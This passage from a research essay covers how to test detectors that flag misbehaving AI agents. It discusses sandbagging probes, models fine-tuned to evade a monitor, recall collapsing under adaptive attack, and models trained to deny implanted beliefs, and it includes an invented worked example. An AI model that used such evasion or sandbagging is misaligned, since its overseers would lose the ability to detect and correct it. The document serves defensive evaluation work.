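The threshold also needs a safety margin. With a 5% FPR limit and 100 benign cases, Gao's rule flags only scores above the second-highest benign score, while a simple percentile would use roughly the fifth-highest. With 372 cases, the cut-off is the twelfth-highest. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to set any threshold, so the monitor flagged nothing. Gao reported this as an abstention rather than an FPR of 0%, which would have been accurate but misleading.

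All of these calculations assume that future cases come from the same population as the sample. On AgentDojo, Gao set a threshold for a 10% false-positive budget, and it flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases, or 19%. If the calibration and test cases had come from one population, a result that bad would occur less than once in 500 tries. This happened even though nobody was trying to evade the monitor. An adversary changes the population deliberately, and a larger sample of planted cases would narrow the interval around the old estimate without making it apply to the new population.

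The effective sample size is also often smaller than the number of test items. Miller points out that if the answers to a group of questions are always all right or all wrong, the whole group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

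For detectors, the group that matters most is the model, as it was for the sandbagging probe. Three hundred transcripts from one optimised model count as one case for estimating how optimisation affects models in general. If five separately optimised models all evade the probe, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 55% of such training runs would produce a model that evades it. If none of the five does, up to 45% of runs might still succeed, however many transcripts the tester reads from each model.

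### What a report should contain

A report should plot the static and adaptive curves on the same axes so that readers can find the adaptive gap at the FPR they can tolerate. In structural damage monitoring too, inspection methods can be compared only when their false-alarm probabilities are equal, according to *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026). The FPR axis should be logarithmic, since the part below 1% is otherwise too narrow to read. The report should also show the benign cases used for each curve, including the matched harmless models that exposed the sandbagging probe's weakness.

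The adaptive curve needs a description of its adversary class, as recommended in the 2019 evaluation guidelines, and of the effort spent on the attack. Effort includes attempts, queries to the detector, computing time and people's time. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* reports that each retraining took under four minutes but acknowledges that the team didn't log the attacker's total time or number of queries. Readers can tell that evasion took little computing time, but not how much skilled work it took. An operator would want to know how much of that work a would-be attacker would need to do.

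A report should give recall at both the old threshold and a threshold reset to the original FPR, so that readers can tell whether recall fell because the threshold is outdated or because the detector now separates the classes less well. It should also give results for a refitted detector and describe the labels used, because they made the difference between 15% and 99% recall in Keenan and colleagues' tests.

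Every recall figure also needs proof that the model was misbehaving under the conditions in which the detector scored it. A small change in the prompt can be enough to stop the misbehavior. The eight planted models sandbagged only under their validation prompt, and the detectors' prompt differed from it only in leaving out an instruction to reason step by step and format the answer.

The tester should repeat the optimisation from several random seeds and report the result of each run. The retrained model that failed to sandbag had a normal training loss, so a team that trained only that one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole method. A seed number isn't enough to reproduce a run, because the same seed gave identical weights when rerun on the same machine but different weights on another.

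Finally, the tester should set the rule for passing before seeing any results. Recall at two thresholds, across several refits and five seeds, can be summarized in so many ways that one of them will nearly always look good.

### A filled-in example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to use a probe to flag agents that pursue a hidden side task and commissions a test.

| Item | Entry |
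|---|---|
| Unit of an alarm | One whole transcript |
| Threshold | Set for a 1% FPR on 2,000 benign transcripts, including harmless fine-tuned models |
| FPR on 2,000 new benign transcripts | 1.2% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.8%) |
| Adversary class | Can fine-tune the model; knows the probe's design but not its weights; sees scores |
| Effort | 10,000 scored transcripts per run; two people for one week |
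| Behaviour that must survive | Success at the side task of at least 70% |
| Pass rule, fixed in advance | With the threshold reset, recall of at least 50% in every run where the behaviour survives, and at least four such runs |

The testers optimise five copies of the model from different seeds. For each copy that still does the side task, they collect 300 transcripts in which it succeeded.

| Model | Success at side task | Recall, old threshold | Recall, reset threshold | Recall, refitted on ordinary cases |
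|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Run 1 | 78% | 12% | 55% | 81% |
| Run 2 | 76% | 9% | 61% | 84% |
| Run 3 | 79% | 31% | 66% | 88% |
| Run 4 | 11% | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Run 5 | 77% | 5% | 22% | 40% |

The probe fails because of run 5. The probe's average recall at the reset threshold is 51%, so a tester who chose the pass rule after seeing the results could have declared a pass by averaging across runs. Run 4 does not count for or against the probe, because the model in that run lost the behaviour.

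At the old threshold, average recall falls by 80 points, from 94% to 14%. Resetting the threshold recovers 37 of those points, and the other 43 are the average adaptive gap. In run 5 the gap is 72 points. The FPR at the old threshold fell below 0.1% in all four scored runs, so this company would have noticed that it was getting far fewer alarms.

A company that trains its own models, keeps the probe out of training and controls access to the weights could still reasonably plan around 94% recall, with some allowance for natural cases being harder to detect than planted ones. A company that runs models supplied by someone else should assume recall of at most about 5% if it leaves the threshold alone and 22% if it resets it, since two people working for another week might push both figures lower.

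### The experiment that would decide between the views

The three views lead to different predictions about misbehaviour that nobody planted, and an experiment could test those predictions if they were recorded beforehand. A developer would freeze a probe and its threshold, then publish the static curve and an estimated worst-case curve for each of several adversary classes. The developer would then measure recall on natural bad cases from ordinary use, on requests from outside attackers with a limited number of attempts, and on models whose training had rewarded low probe scores.

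If recall stayed near the static curve in ordinary use and against outside attackers, the first view would be right for most operators. If recall fell towards the lowest adaptive curve even in ordinary use, that would support the second view. If the third view is right, recall in each setting will match the estimate for that setting's adversary class and differ from the estimates for the other classes. If recall were unrelated to the published classes, that would count against the third view.

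Recall is hardest to measure in ordinary use, partly because bad cases are so rare. If 10 of 100,000 transcripts were bad, a reviewer who read 50,000 unflagged ones would expect to find about five misses at 4% recall and would probably find none at 95%, which is enough to tell those two apart. Telling 80% recall from 95% would be hard, because the reviewer would expect only one miss at 80% and a quarter of a miss at 95%.

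The reviewer would also have to recognise a bad transcript. Smith and colleagues argue that apparent deception that wasn't staged is often at least as hard to label as the staged kind, because it has more innocent explanations. They had hoped to avoid this problem by training a known belief into a model and then catching it lying about that belief. But such training doesn't always implant the belief, and if the model has also learned to deny it, asking the model won't show whether it holds the belief. They see more promise in beliefs that change how a model acts as well as what it says. For example, a model can be trained to hold a belief about the user's gender that affects its behaviour even though it won't reveal the belief directly.

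Cost is also a problem on frontier models, because the independent unit is a training run and no developer is likely to repeat its largest run five times to get a confidence interval for a probe's recall. The third setting would also require the developer to train its most capable model to evade the developer's own monitor, which many people would consider too dangerous to try. Outside researchers can't run the experiment instead because they don't have the weights and activations.

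A more realistic plan would run every setting on small open-weight models with many seeds and use the results to predict recall on one frontier model. It would then check that prediction on observable misconduct, such as false reports about actions that leave a record. If the prediction were clearly wrong, that would show that the small-model results don't carry over. A match would be encouraging, but the evidence would come from only one frontier model.
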